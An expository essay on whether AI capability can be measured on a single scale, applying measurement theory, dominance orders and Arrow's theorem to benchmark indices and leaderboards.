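# Does a single scale of AI capability exist? An analysis by measurement theory

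## What it takes for a number to measure something

Measurement theory studies when numbers can stand for facts about things. It developed around physics and psychology, and its standard examples are length, temperature, loudness and test scores. The same questions now arise about AI, because people describe AI systems as more or less capable and often attach a number. A prominent example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into "a single capability scale". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 points on it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the speed-up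 to April 2024.

These reports rest on two ordinary claims: "model A is more capable than model B" and "capability grew faster this year than last". The claim about growth requires much more to be true, even though the two sound alike.

Suppose A, B and C are the best systems of three successive years, each more capable than the one before, and this ordering is all we know. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 record the order correctly and show progress speeding up, with a gain of 2 after a gain of 1. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1 and 2, which keep the same order but show steady progress. Their negative reciprocals are −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which also keep the order but show progress slowing, since the second gain is half the first. "C is more capable than B" is true on all three sets of scores, but "progress sped up" is true only on the first. Defending the claim that progress sped up therefore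 requires some fact about the systems that favours the first set of scores over the others.

### From comparisons to numbers

The representational theory of measurement is the standard account of such facts. It grew out of a dispute over whether anyone could measure human sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question from 1932 to 1940 and ended about as divided as it began, as Stevens (1946) recounted in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement needs an operation like addition. Two rods laid end to end have a joint length, but there is no comparable way to combine two sensations of loudness. The same is true of two chatbots. Luce and Suppes, who helped to found the representational theory, conclude in *Representational Measurement Theory* that the physicists were right that the classical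 models of measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but wrong to infer that psychology could have no measurement at all. An order by itself can support numbers, and richer structures can support more informative scales. Conjoint measurement, for example, derives equal intervals from the order of outcomes that depend jointly on two or more factors.

Measurement theory starts with a set of objects and an observable relation among them. For weight, the objects might be stones and the relation "at least as heavy as", which we can test with a pan balance. A representation theorem gives conditions that guarantee numbers can represent the relation. For weight, this means there is a function f that assigns each stone a number, with f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as heavy as b.

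Numbers can represent a bare ordering if the relation is transitive and connected. Transitive means that if a is at least as heavy as b, and b is at least as heavy as c, then a is at least as heavy as c. Connected means that for every pair, a is at least as heavy as b, or b is at least as heavy as a, or both, in which case they tie. Both properties are also necessary, because ≥ among numbers is itself transitive and connected. A relation with both properties is called a weak order, and it allows ties. In October 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both stood at 166 on the Epoch index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

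*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) proves that the two facts suffice by giving a procedure for assigning the numbers, which can be done by hand. Objects that tie go into one group, and the groups are taken one at a time, in any order. The first group gets 0. Each later group gets a higher number than all the earlier groups if it ranks above them, a lower number if it ranks below them, and a fraction between its two neighbours' numbers if it falls between them. There is always another fraction between any two, so a suitable number is always available. The proof covers every finite collection, and therefore any list of AI systems that people could draw up.

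Ties can make transitivity fail. A listener may find tone a as loud as tone b, and b as loud as c, but still hear a as louder than c. The same can happen with index scores if overlapping error margins count as ties. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1, 142.6 to 147.3 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro then ties with both o1 and o3, but o3 is still ahead of o1. Suppes and Zinnes handle the case of the tones with a weaker structure, the semiorder, whose basic relation is "definitely greater than", so this failure is probably only a nuisance.

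Connectedness is the harder condition for AI to meet. If one system is better at mathematics and another at operating a web browser, it is unclear whether either is "at least as capable" as the other. A transitive ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared is a partial order, and Suppes and Zinnes note that partial orders have no natural representation by numbers.

### Which other numbers would do as well

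Once suitable numbers exist, a uniqueness theorem shows which other numbers would work equally well. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives the example of a weak order in which a person ranks a handful of items by preference. If the numbers assigned to the items match the ranking, any strictly increasing transformation of those numbers matches it equally well.

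An ordinal scale records only the order of the things it measures. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the textbook example. It ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) according to which mineral scratches which. Squaring every number, so that the scale ran from 1 to 100, would lose no information about scratching because the order would stay the same.

Celsius temperature allows much less freedom in choosing the numbers. Converting to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which changes the unit and moves the zero but preserves the ratios of differences. The step from 30 to 50 °C is twice the step from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees, still two to one. Ratios of the temperatures themselves are not preserved, since the number 60 is twice 30, but 60 °C and 30 °C are 140 and 86 °F. Celsius is therefore an interval scale. Length has a natural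 zero, so only the unit can change. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, which makes length a ratio scale.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same classification to AI. The interval entry in the table below involves an item response model, a statistical model of how the chance of success depends on a system's ability and a task's difficulty.

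| Scale | Allowed transformations | Standard example | Perrier's AI example | A comparison that has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness | rank on a leaderboard | a exceeds b |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Celsius | a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model | the gap from a to b is twice the gap from c to d |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | length | training time, energy use, parameter count | a is twice b |

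The ratio entries all describe what goes into a system. None of them describes what the system can do.

The type of a scale depends on the procedure behind it and can improve when the procedure does. Mohs hardness is ordinal, but later hardness tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, yield ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Even if a scale of AI capability is only ordinal today, an interval scale may be possible later. Suppes and Zinnes use the example of a spring balance to show that evenly spaced marks on a dial are no evidence of the scale type. If the underlying measurement gave only an order, so would the readings. Likewise, the even spacing of points on the vertical axis of a capability chart is no evidence that the scale is interval.

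In measurement theory, a numerical statement is meaningful if its truth does not change under any transformation that the scale allows. Comparisons of means can fail this test when scores are ordinal. Luce and Suppes take two sets of ordinal scores, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6}. The second has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. If the scores are relabeled in the same order, so that the sets become {1, 5, 6} and {2, 2.1, 6.1}, the first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. The first set has the higher median both times. If the sets were the models of two companies, and only the order of the models were known, there would be no answer to whose models are more capable on average.

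A statement can be meaningless in this sense and still be useful. Stevens thought it was improper to take means of ordinal scores but conceded that doing so often led to fruitful results. Suppes and Zinnes say something similar about mental tests. The number of correct answers is a valid count and may predict success at college or in a job, but then the prediction is its only justification. The same applies to benchmarks. It is meaningful to say that a system that solves 80 of 100 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 40, but it does not follow that the first system is twice as capable.

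### Systems, tasks and success rates

For AI, the objects are systems and the observations are their results on tasks. Results vary from one run to the next, so the basic observation is a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Success rates are numbers, so ranking systems by their success rates on a single task always produces a weak order. A system's ability profile is the list of its performance levels on several tasks or abilities, such as 90% on school algebra, 60% on repairing software and 30% on reading floor plans. Ranking systems by their whole profiles is more difficult than ranking them on a single task.

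A system's relative strengths and weaknesses can be easier to establish than its overall level. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) inferred each system's level on a range of cognitive dimensions from its performance on tasks. If the model had given each system its own free baseline, the data would still have shown how far each dimension lay above or below that system's average, but they would not have determined its overall level. Placing the systems relative to one another required the further assumption that they all shared one baseline.

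The "system" being measured must also be a definite object. A model's name is not enough to specify it, because results depend on the prompt, the tools the model can use and how much computing it may use. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, contains runs of the same model with different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. For its capability rankings, *Messier* uses whichever scaffold succeeded most often for each model and benchmark. That is a reasonable way to define what a model can do at its best, but the same name may then refer to a model with one scaffold on one benchmark and a different scaffold on another.

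The choice of tools and budget can also affect claims about growth. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability, it found one in three of them. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions may explain the difference, but warns that the benchmark's early data cover only about a year. Whether capability sped up may have no single answer until the tools and budget are specified.

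### What a capability score might be a score of

Perrier proposes that AI research adopt the representational theory, where the observed relation is "is at least as capable as", and combine it with the mathematics of probability and the practical science of instruments and tests. The proposal is a research programme with few results so far, and Perrier warns that a single linear scale of capability might not exist. Perrier also takes a side in an old dispute over what a scale measures when one exists.

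Operationalists hold that the measuring procedure determines the meaning of a quantity. In the strongest version, given by the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are, strictly speaking, two different quantities. Realists hold that measurement estimates something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. They argue that it is otherwise hard to see what scientists mean by accuracy and error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* treats milder versions of the two views as compatible.

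Operationalism defines capability as whatever a given index measures, which makes a capability scale easy to construct. But then two indices that rank the same systems differently don't disagree, because they measure different things. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, makes the related point that evaluators should say what a higher score means, since different theories define capabilities that are not directly comparable. The realist definition in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is riskier. It describes a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and there may be no single property that does so for tasks in general. Perrier, who calls this position "methodological realism", assumes that stable properties of this kind exist and counts the success of the resulting measurements as evidence for them.

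The dispute between operationalists and realists matters little to whether an order exists. An operationalist who publishes a ranking still needs a relation that is transitive and connected, and a realist who cannot find one has evidence against a single quantity. Equal intervals are more contentious. Ernst Mach noticed in 1896 that the fluids in thermometers expand at different rates, and that these rates are not linearly related, so two temperature intervals that are equal on one thermometer can be unequal on a thermometer with a different fluid. He concluded that there is no fact about which intervals are equal until people choose a standard fluid. Benchmarks may relate to capability in roughly the same way, so that two differences in capability that are equal on one benchmark are unequal on another.

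### Order, intervals and summary

Three questions about capability need separate evidence, though they are easy to confuse. Is there an order, so that "at least as capable as" is transitive and holds in at least one direction between any two systems? Are the intervals equal, so that a five-point gain represents the same increase in capability near the bottom of the scale as near the top? And does one number summarise the data well enough to predict most of a system's results?

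A number can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The Mohs scale orders minerals by hardness, but its intervals aren't equal. A good summary can also exist without an order. Taller people tend to be heavier, so a single number for "size" would predict height and weight fairly well, but in many pairs the taller person is the lighter one. Likewise, the general factor, a statistical summary of the variation that many test scores share, can summarize those scores well without establishing an order. Such summaries always lose some information. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, relies on the Epoch index but acknowledges that any single index flattens a profile of many dimensions into one number.

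*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, using an equation that leaves all three questions implicit. It sets a model's score on a benchmark equal to σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope specific to the benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. Each model gets one C, so the equation assumes that the models have an order. The choice of curve determines how far apart the values of C lie, so the intervals are also partly an assumption. A close fit to the data would show that one number summarises the scores well, but not that every benchmark puts the models in the same order, or that a different curve, with different intervals, would fit worse.

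## When one system is better at some tasks and worse at others

An index that gives each system one number ranks or ties any two systems, whatever their results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose equation assumes one number per model, acknowledges that model A might be better than model B at coding but worse at tasks that mix text and images. To rank such a pair, somebody has to decide how much coding matters compared with the other tasks. That decision isn't needed when one system is better at both.

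### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Suppose three systems have these success rates on three tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A dominates B because it is ahead on all three tasks. C is not comparable with either, because it trails both on task 1 but leads both on tasks 2 and 3.

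Suppose we score each system by a weighted average of its results, with a positive weight on every task. A beats B whatever the weights are, because A's lead on each task adds to its total. Whether A beats C depends on the weights, because each is ahead on some task, and a heavy enough weight on that task puts it ahead overall. The same is true of any two systems with different profiles when neither dominates the other. So one system dominates another exactly when it scores higher under every positive weighting.

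Dominance also depends only on how the systems rank on each task. Squaring every success rate on task 1, or taking logarithms of the scores on task 2, does not change which system is ahead on either task. "A dominates B" is therefore meaningful in the technical sense even if the scores on each task form only an ordinal scale.

### Three rankings that fit

Dominance is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared, so it gives a partial order. A full ranking that keeps every comparison in a partial order is a linear extension of it. Here the only comparison to keep is A above B, and C can go first, in the middle or last. Suitable weights produce each of the three rankings:

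| Weights on tasks 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.60 | C, A, B |
| one third each | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 | A and C tie, then B |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.60 | A, B, C |

If tasks 2 and 3 split the remaining weight equally, C ranks first when the weight on task 1 is below 1/3 and last when it is above 5/7.

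A and C tie under equal weights, which look neutral, but the tie also depends on how the tasks are scored. Scoring task 1 by the square of the success rate ranks the systems in the same order on that task, but it makes A win under equal weights.

Incomparability is different from a tie. If A tied with C, and C with B, then A would have to tie with B, but A dominates B. A small improvement would also break a tie, but it can leave two systems incomparable. If A's success rate on task 1 rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the new version beats the old one but is still not comparable with C. Had A and C been tied, the new version would beat C. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (2007), which studies how to sort partially ordered collections, distinguishes pairs that nobody has compared yet from pairs that are inherently incomparable. More testing would settle the first kind, but A and C are the second kind,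 so no amount of testing will show which is more capable.

Some linear extensions do not match the ranking from any weighted average. For example, suppose two specialists have profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an all-rounder has (0.4, 0.4). No system dominates the all-rounder, so some linear extension ranks it first. But every weighted average gives the all-rounder 0.4 and at least one specialist 0.5 or more, so none ranks the all-rounder first.

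### Why a number always exists

Each system's score can be the number of systems it dominates. In the example, A scores 1, and B and C score 0. If one system dominates another, it also dominates every system the other dominates. Its count includes all of those plus the other system itself, so its score is higher. This procedure works for any finite collection, whether of AI systems, college applicants or kitchen knives.

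It is therefore trivial that some number respects dominance, and we learn nothing about AI from it. The count and the equal-weight average both respect dominance, but the count ties B with C, while the average puts C well ahead. The question is whether anything about the systems favours one of these rankings over the others.

The count and the average also fall short of a true representation. They always give a dominating system the higher number, but a higher number would also have to imply dominance, and it doesn't. As *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) notes, no single function can capture all of such an order. It would make every pair of systems comparable, including pairs in which neither dominates the other.

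An ordinal scale of capability is therefore possible without weights only if, for every pair of systems, one dominates the other or the two have identical profiles. Only one ranking is then consistent with dominance, and every set of positive weights produces it.

### Guttman's perfect scale

Data in which every pair of profiles is comparable form a Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who described such data in the 1940s. Suppose a teacher tests pupils on addition, the multiplication table, multiplying large numbers, and long division. Four pass-or-fail tests allow 16 patterns of results. If every pupil who passes a later test also passes all the earlier ones, only five patterns can occur, and the teacher can work out a pupil's whole pattern from the number of passes. A pupil with two passes, for example, passed addition and the multiplication table and failed the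 other two tests.

The hypothesis that data form a Guttman scale is refuted by one pupil who can do long division but fails the multiplication table. Such a scale is "unidimensional" in the strict sense, since one ordering of the pupils explains the results on every test. Perfect Guttman scales are rare in practice, but approximate ones occur for narrow skills and for things like ownership of household appliances. Guttman measured how close data came to a perfect scale by the share of entries that the scale reproduces correctly.

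When results are success rates instead of passes and failures, the condition orders the systems but not necessarily the tasks. For example, system A might have success rates of 0.2 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2, while system B has rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The two systems form a Guttman scale because B does better on both tasks, but task 2 is harder than task 1 for A and easier for B.

### How much dominance settles in practice

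Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, looked for undominated models in three collections of human votes. In each vote, a user picks the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For each category of request, such as mathematics or coding, they averaged each model's win rates against the others. They counted a model as dominated only if another model had a higher average in every category.

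| Collection | Models | Categories | Undominated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (general chat) | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Search Arena | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 3 |

In the general collection, dominance rules out 32 of the 35 models as the best choice for anyone, at least on these categories. But no model in any of the three collections dominates all the others, so none of the collections meets Guttman's condition.

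Chance may account for some of the undominated models. The search collection has 4,305 votes for 72 scores. About 120 votes are behind each score, so its standard error is roughly five percentage points. One unlucky result among nine categories is enough to hide a real case of dominance. The votes also record what users prefer, which is not quite the same as what a model can do.

Dominance may be better at identifying the worst systems than at ranking the best ones. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) compared optimizers, which are algorithms that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and built a partial order for each test function. The three most typical partial orders agreed that random search lost to every other method and that one other method lost to all except random search, but they had no agreed order for the best methods. An earlier analysis of the same optimizers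 had produced one overall ranking, and *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* questions whether such a ranking is reasonable.

### Several rankings instead of one

Several rankings together can represent a partial order that a single ranking cannot. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of full rankings from which we can recover it by keeping only the comparisons that are the same in all of them. For A, B and C it is two. A is above B in both "A, B, C" and "C, A, B", and the two rankings differ on every other pair. Task 1 gives the first ranking, and tasks 2 and 3 both give the second, so leaving out task 3 would not change the partial order.

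The dimension can equal the number of tasks but never exceed it. Take three tasks, and for each one a specialist that can do only that task and a generalist that can do only the other two. Each generalist dominates two of the specialists but is not comparable with the one that can do the task it lacks. To record this, at least one ranking must put that specialist above the generalist. No ranking can do this for two of the pairs. If it put specialist 1 above generalist 1 and specialist 2 above generalist 2, dominance would also require it to put generalist 1 above specialist 2 and generalist 2 above specialist 1, so specialist 1 would rank above itself. The three pairs therefore require three rankings, and the same construction with ten tasks requires ten.

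A computer can quickly check whether two rankings are enough for a given partial order. Checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for large collections.

A partial order can be represented by numbers as well as by rankings. A multi-utility representation is a family of functions such that one system is at least as capable as another exactly when every function gives the first system a number at least as high as the second's. An ability profile is such a family, with one function for each task. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests reading the partial order as the unanimous verdict of a group of judges, each with a complete ranking. On this reading, A and C are not comparable because the judges disagree, even though each judge's own ranking may be definite.

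More information about the scores can reduce the disagreement. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compares classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on several quality measures at once. If all the measures are ordinal, one classifier ranks above another only if it comes out ahead on average under every function that preserves the order of the scores. If the gaps between scores on some measures also have meaning, fewer functions have to agree, so more pairs of classifiers can be ranked. Information about gaps can therefore help to rank classifiers, even though a ranking seems to require only information about order.

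A leaderboard may need to publish only a few rankings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) selects a small portfolio of rankings to replace a single global one. Under its loosest criterion, one ranking, based on domain knowledge, was enough for 95% coverage. A stricter criterion required five, including one for creative writing in Portuguese and one for domain knowledge in Romanian. This is a looser goal than recovering a partial order exactly, but a few rankings are much shorter than a full table of results.

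### Infinitely many possible systems

A scale for all possible profiles, such as every pair of success rates between 0 and 1 on two tasks, must cover infinitely many profiles. It may then be impossible to represent their order with numbers, even if that order is transitive and connected.

In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu worked out what else is needed. One sufficient condition is that there is a countable set of reference profiles, meaning one that can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, such that whenever one profile ranks above another, some reference profile lies between them or ties with one of them. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) restates a better-known version of the theorem, which requires the order to be continuous. Roughly, if x ranks above y, then every profile close enough to x must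 also rank above y. On any reasonably well-behaved space, including the square of all pairs of success rates, a continuous weak order can be represented by a continuous function.

The lexicographic order compares every pair of profiles and is transitive, but it isn't continuous. It ranks profiles by task 1 and uses task 2 only to break exact ties, as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. For example, (0.5, 0.9) ranks above (0.5, 0.1), but raising the second profile's task 1 score by 0.001, or by any smaller amount, reverses the ranking.

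No real-valued function represents this order. If one did, then for each success rate x on task 1, it would assign a higher number to the profile (x, 1) than to (x, 0), and there would be a rational number between the two. The intervals for different values of x cannot overlap, because every profile with a higher x ranks above every profile with a lower one. Each x would therefore have a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of x between 0 and 1 but only countably many rational numbers.

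This problem can't arise with benchmark data, which cover finitely many systems. It does show that an order can rank every pair of systems and still have no numerical scale, as the lexicographic order does. Conversely, many assignments of numbers respect dominance among A, B and C, although dominance doesn't rank every pair of them.

### Which tasks count

So far the list of tasks has been fixed. Suppose a developer teaches A to convert Roman numerals and changes nothing else. If that task is on the list, the new version dominates the old one and is more capable. This seems acceptable, since an order doesn't measure the size of the improvement. It is more troubling that one trivial skill can make a weak system incomparable with a far stronger one. If B converts Roman numerals with a success rate of 0.9 and A with a rate of only 0.8, then adding this task to the list means that A no longer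 dominates B, even though A does better on the other three tasks.

If two systems differ only on a task that nobody needs, the better one dominates by the usual definition. Shan and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a lead on every objective, so neither system dominates. Their reason is that a user who cares only about an objective on which the two models tie has no performance reason to reject either, and might choose by price. Another option is to remove the useless task from the list, which makes the systems tie but amounts to giving the task a weight of zero. Dominance is therefore free of weights only after somebody has decided which weights are zero, although this is a much smaller decision than setting all of them.

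Whether two systems can be ranked also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If a benchmark averages tasks 1 and 2 into one score, A gets 0.75, B gets 0.60 and C gets 0.70. C now dominates B, although the two were not comparable before. A benchmark score is itself an average over many items, so it already has weights built in.

A new version of a model can dominate the old one when they are compared by benchmark but not when they are compared by item. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. In four of the five updates within a model family, the new version scored higher on all six, so it dominated the old one by benchmark. No update dominated by item on any benchmark, because the new version always failed some of the items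 the old one had solved, from 2.6% to 55.2% of them. Each model answered each item once, so some of these losses may be items on which both versions succeed about half the time. Success rates over repeated attempts would probably show fewer reversals, but it would be surprising if they showed none.

Adding tasks can turn a tie into dominance, but it can never make two incomparable systems comparable. If the result on each task were an independent coin flip, one system in a pair would dominate the other with probability 1/4 on three tasks and 1/512 on ten. Real results are far from independent, which is why dominance could still eliminate most of the models in the general chat collection.

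If every possible task counts, no system dominates another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for agents that act in an environment and collect rewards, when the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate. Suppose agent B dominates agent A. The two must act differently at some point, or they would earn the same rewards everywhere. One environment on the list leads up to that point, then gives the full reward forever to any agent that acts as A does and nothing to any other. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't dominate A.

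Weights restore a full ranking of these agents, but the ranking then depends almost entirely on the weights. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with greater weight on simpler ones. What counts as simple depends on the choice of a reference computer, and Leike and Hutter show that an agent with the highest possible score under one reference computer can score close to the minimum under another. They also show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference computer.

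## Combining many rankings into one

People often compare two things overall even when each is better in some respect. One country may hold fairer elections while another protects civil liberties better, and people still argue about which is more democratic. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study words of this kind, such as "healthy" and "athletic". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on their hearts, joints and freedom from disease, and on how these are combined. "Capable" seems to be another such word. If so, whether one AI system is more capable than another depends on which ways of combining tasks are acceptable, and on whether those ways rank the two systems in the same order.

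### Tasks as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply it to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters, so each task's ranking of the models is one ballot. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only the rankings.

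One of their examples has three systems and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y |

No system dominates another, so we might rank each pair by which system does better on a majority of tasks. X then beats Y by six tasks to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A relation with a cycle isn't transitive, so no set of numbers can represent it.

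Counting wins avoids the cycle. X and Y each outrank another system 10 times and Z does so 7 times, so X and Y tie for first. If a new system W ranks directly below Y on every task, Y gains 9 wins and X gains only 6. Y then leads X by 19 wins to 16, although neither has changed. A developer could therefore lift Y above X by releasing a slightly worse copy of Y.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of this kind has some such defect. His theorem covers methods that use only the order of the systems on each task, and it applies whenever there are at least two tasks and three systems. No method can meet all five of these conditions:

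| Condition | What it requires for AI systems | A method that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible pattern of strengths and weaknesses | Majority rule, used only where the pattern rules out cycles |
| Ordering | The overall ranking is transitive and compares every pair | Majority rule, used everywhere |
| Weak Pareto | A system that is ahead on every task is ahead overall | Alphabetical order |
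| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two | Counting wins |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task always decides which system ranks higher | Ranking by one mathematics benchmark alone |

Weak Pareto is hard to give up, since a system that is better at every task is surely more capable. Dropping non-dictatorship would mean that one task decides the ranking and the others at most break ties. Independence is also attractive for AI, because without it, whether one company's model is more capable than another's can depend on what a third company has released.

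*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) reports that Arrow adopted unrestricted domain because we cannot know in advance which rankings will turn up. This reason also applies to future AI systems, even though the condition looks excessive because it covers systems that nobody expects to see, such as one that proves new theorems but can't count. An ordinal scale requires the ordering condition.

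The proof is short when there are only two tasks and no ties within a task. Suppose X leads Y on task 1 and trails it on task 2, and the method ranks X above Y. By independence, it must do so however other systems perform. Let a third system Z come last on task 1 and between Y and X on task 2. Y beats Z on both tasks, so Y ranks above Z overall, and by transitivity X does too. But X leads Z only on task 1, so by independence the method ranks X above Z whenever X leads Z on task 1 and trails it on task 2. Similar steps extend this to every pair, so task 1 is a dictator. If the method had ranked Y above X, task 2 would be the dictator. X and Y cannot tie overall, because similar steps would then make both tasks dictators.

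### A cycle and a flip in real results

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both defects in HELM MMLU, a set of results for 23 older language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and they rank the models separately in each subject. In formal logic, three of the metrics give these results:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Output length in bytes (lower is better) |
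|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This criterion was easy to meet, because any three models and any three of six metrics could form a cycle. The 22 models with complete results give about 30,000 such combinations per subject.

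To test whether adding a model could reverse the order of two others, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The added model, Llama 2, was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

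The metrics behind these cycles and flips include speed and output length as well as ability. GPT-4 loses to GPT-3.5 because it is slower and its answers are longer, not because it is worse at logic. When all three metrics measured accuracy, majority rule gave a transitive ranking every time, but those metrics differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so they were almost bound to agree. The results show that rankings of which model is better to use can be cyclic, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens with abilities as different as coding and vision.

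### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily a benchmark's overall ranking changes for irrelevant reasons, and tested whether this depends on how much its tasks disagree. They measure this disagreement as diversity, which is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random.

They tested eleven ordinal benchmarks by ranking the top 20% of the models and then searching the other 80% for the group whose addition would change that ranking most. For seven cardinal benchmarks, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones, and searched for the proportions that would change the ranking most. Random answers shrink the differences between models on a task but should keep their order.

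They measured the disturbance in two ways, by the share of pairs that switched order and by the largest move of any one model. Its correlation with diversity was:

| Benchmarks | Share of pairs switched | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Ordinal | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The correlations for ordinal benchmarks may be weaker partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores. They searched for the worst case, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard would usually disrupt the ranking less. Still, on more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

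The test of cardinal benchmarks in effect measures how much the overall ranking depends on the task weights. Replacing 30% of a task's answers with random ones shrinks every gap between models on that task by 30%, which affects the overall ranking in the same way as cutting the task's weight by 30%. On OpenLLM, a benchmark with six varied tasks, changing the weights by at most a factor of two reversed the order of 13% of the pairs among the top 100 models and moved one model by about 45 places.

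A benchmark that repeats one task many times can be perfectly stable, but it measures only that task. Benchmarks combine diverse tasks to measure more than one, but this diversity also makes the result depend on how the tasks are combined.

### Ways around the theorem

If we don't require every pair to be ranked, dominance meets Arrow's other conditions, but it leaves many pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons are so often undefined, since we seem able to say that one person is healthier than another without checking every organ. We could instead give up transitivity and use majority rule, but this can produce cycles.

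A more modest aim is to name the best system without ranking the rest. Using accuracy, time and length, Gordienko and colleagues found that one model beat every other in 3,965 of 4,731 comparisons on HELM MMLU, while majority rule produced a full ranking in 3,825. The difference was larger on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for simpler classifiers, where there was a clear winner on 61 datasets and a full ranking on only 40. Knowing the winner may be enough for somebody choosing a model, but it does not place the models on a scale.

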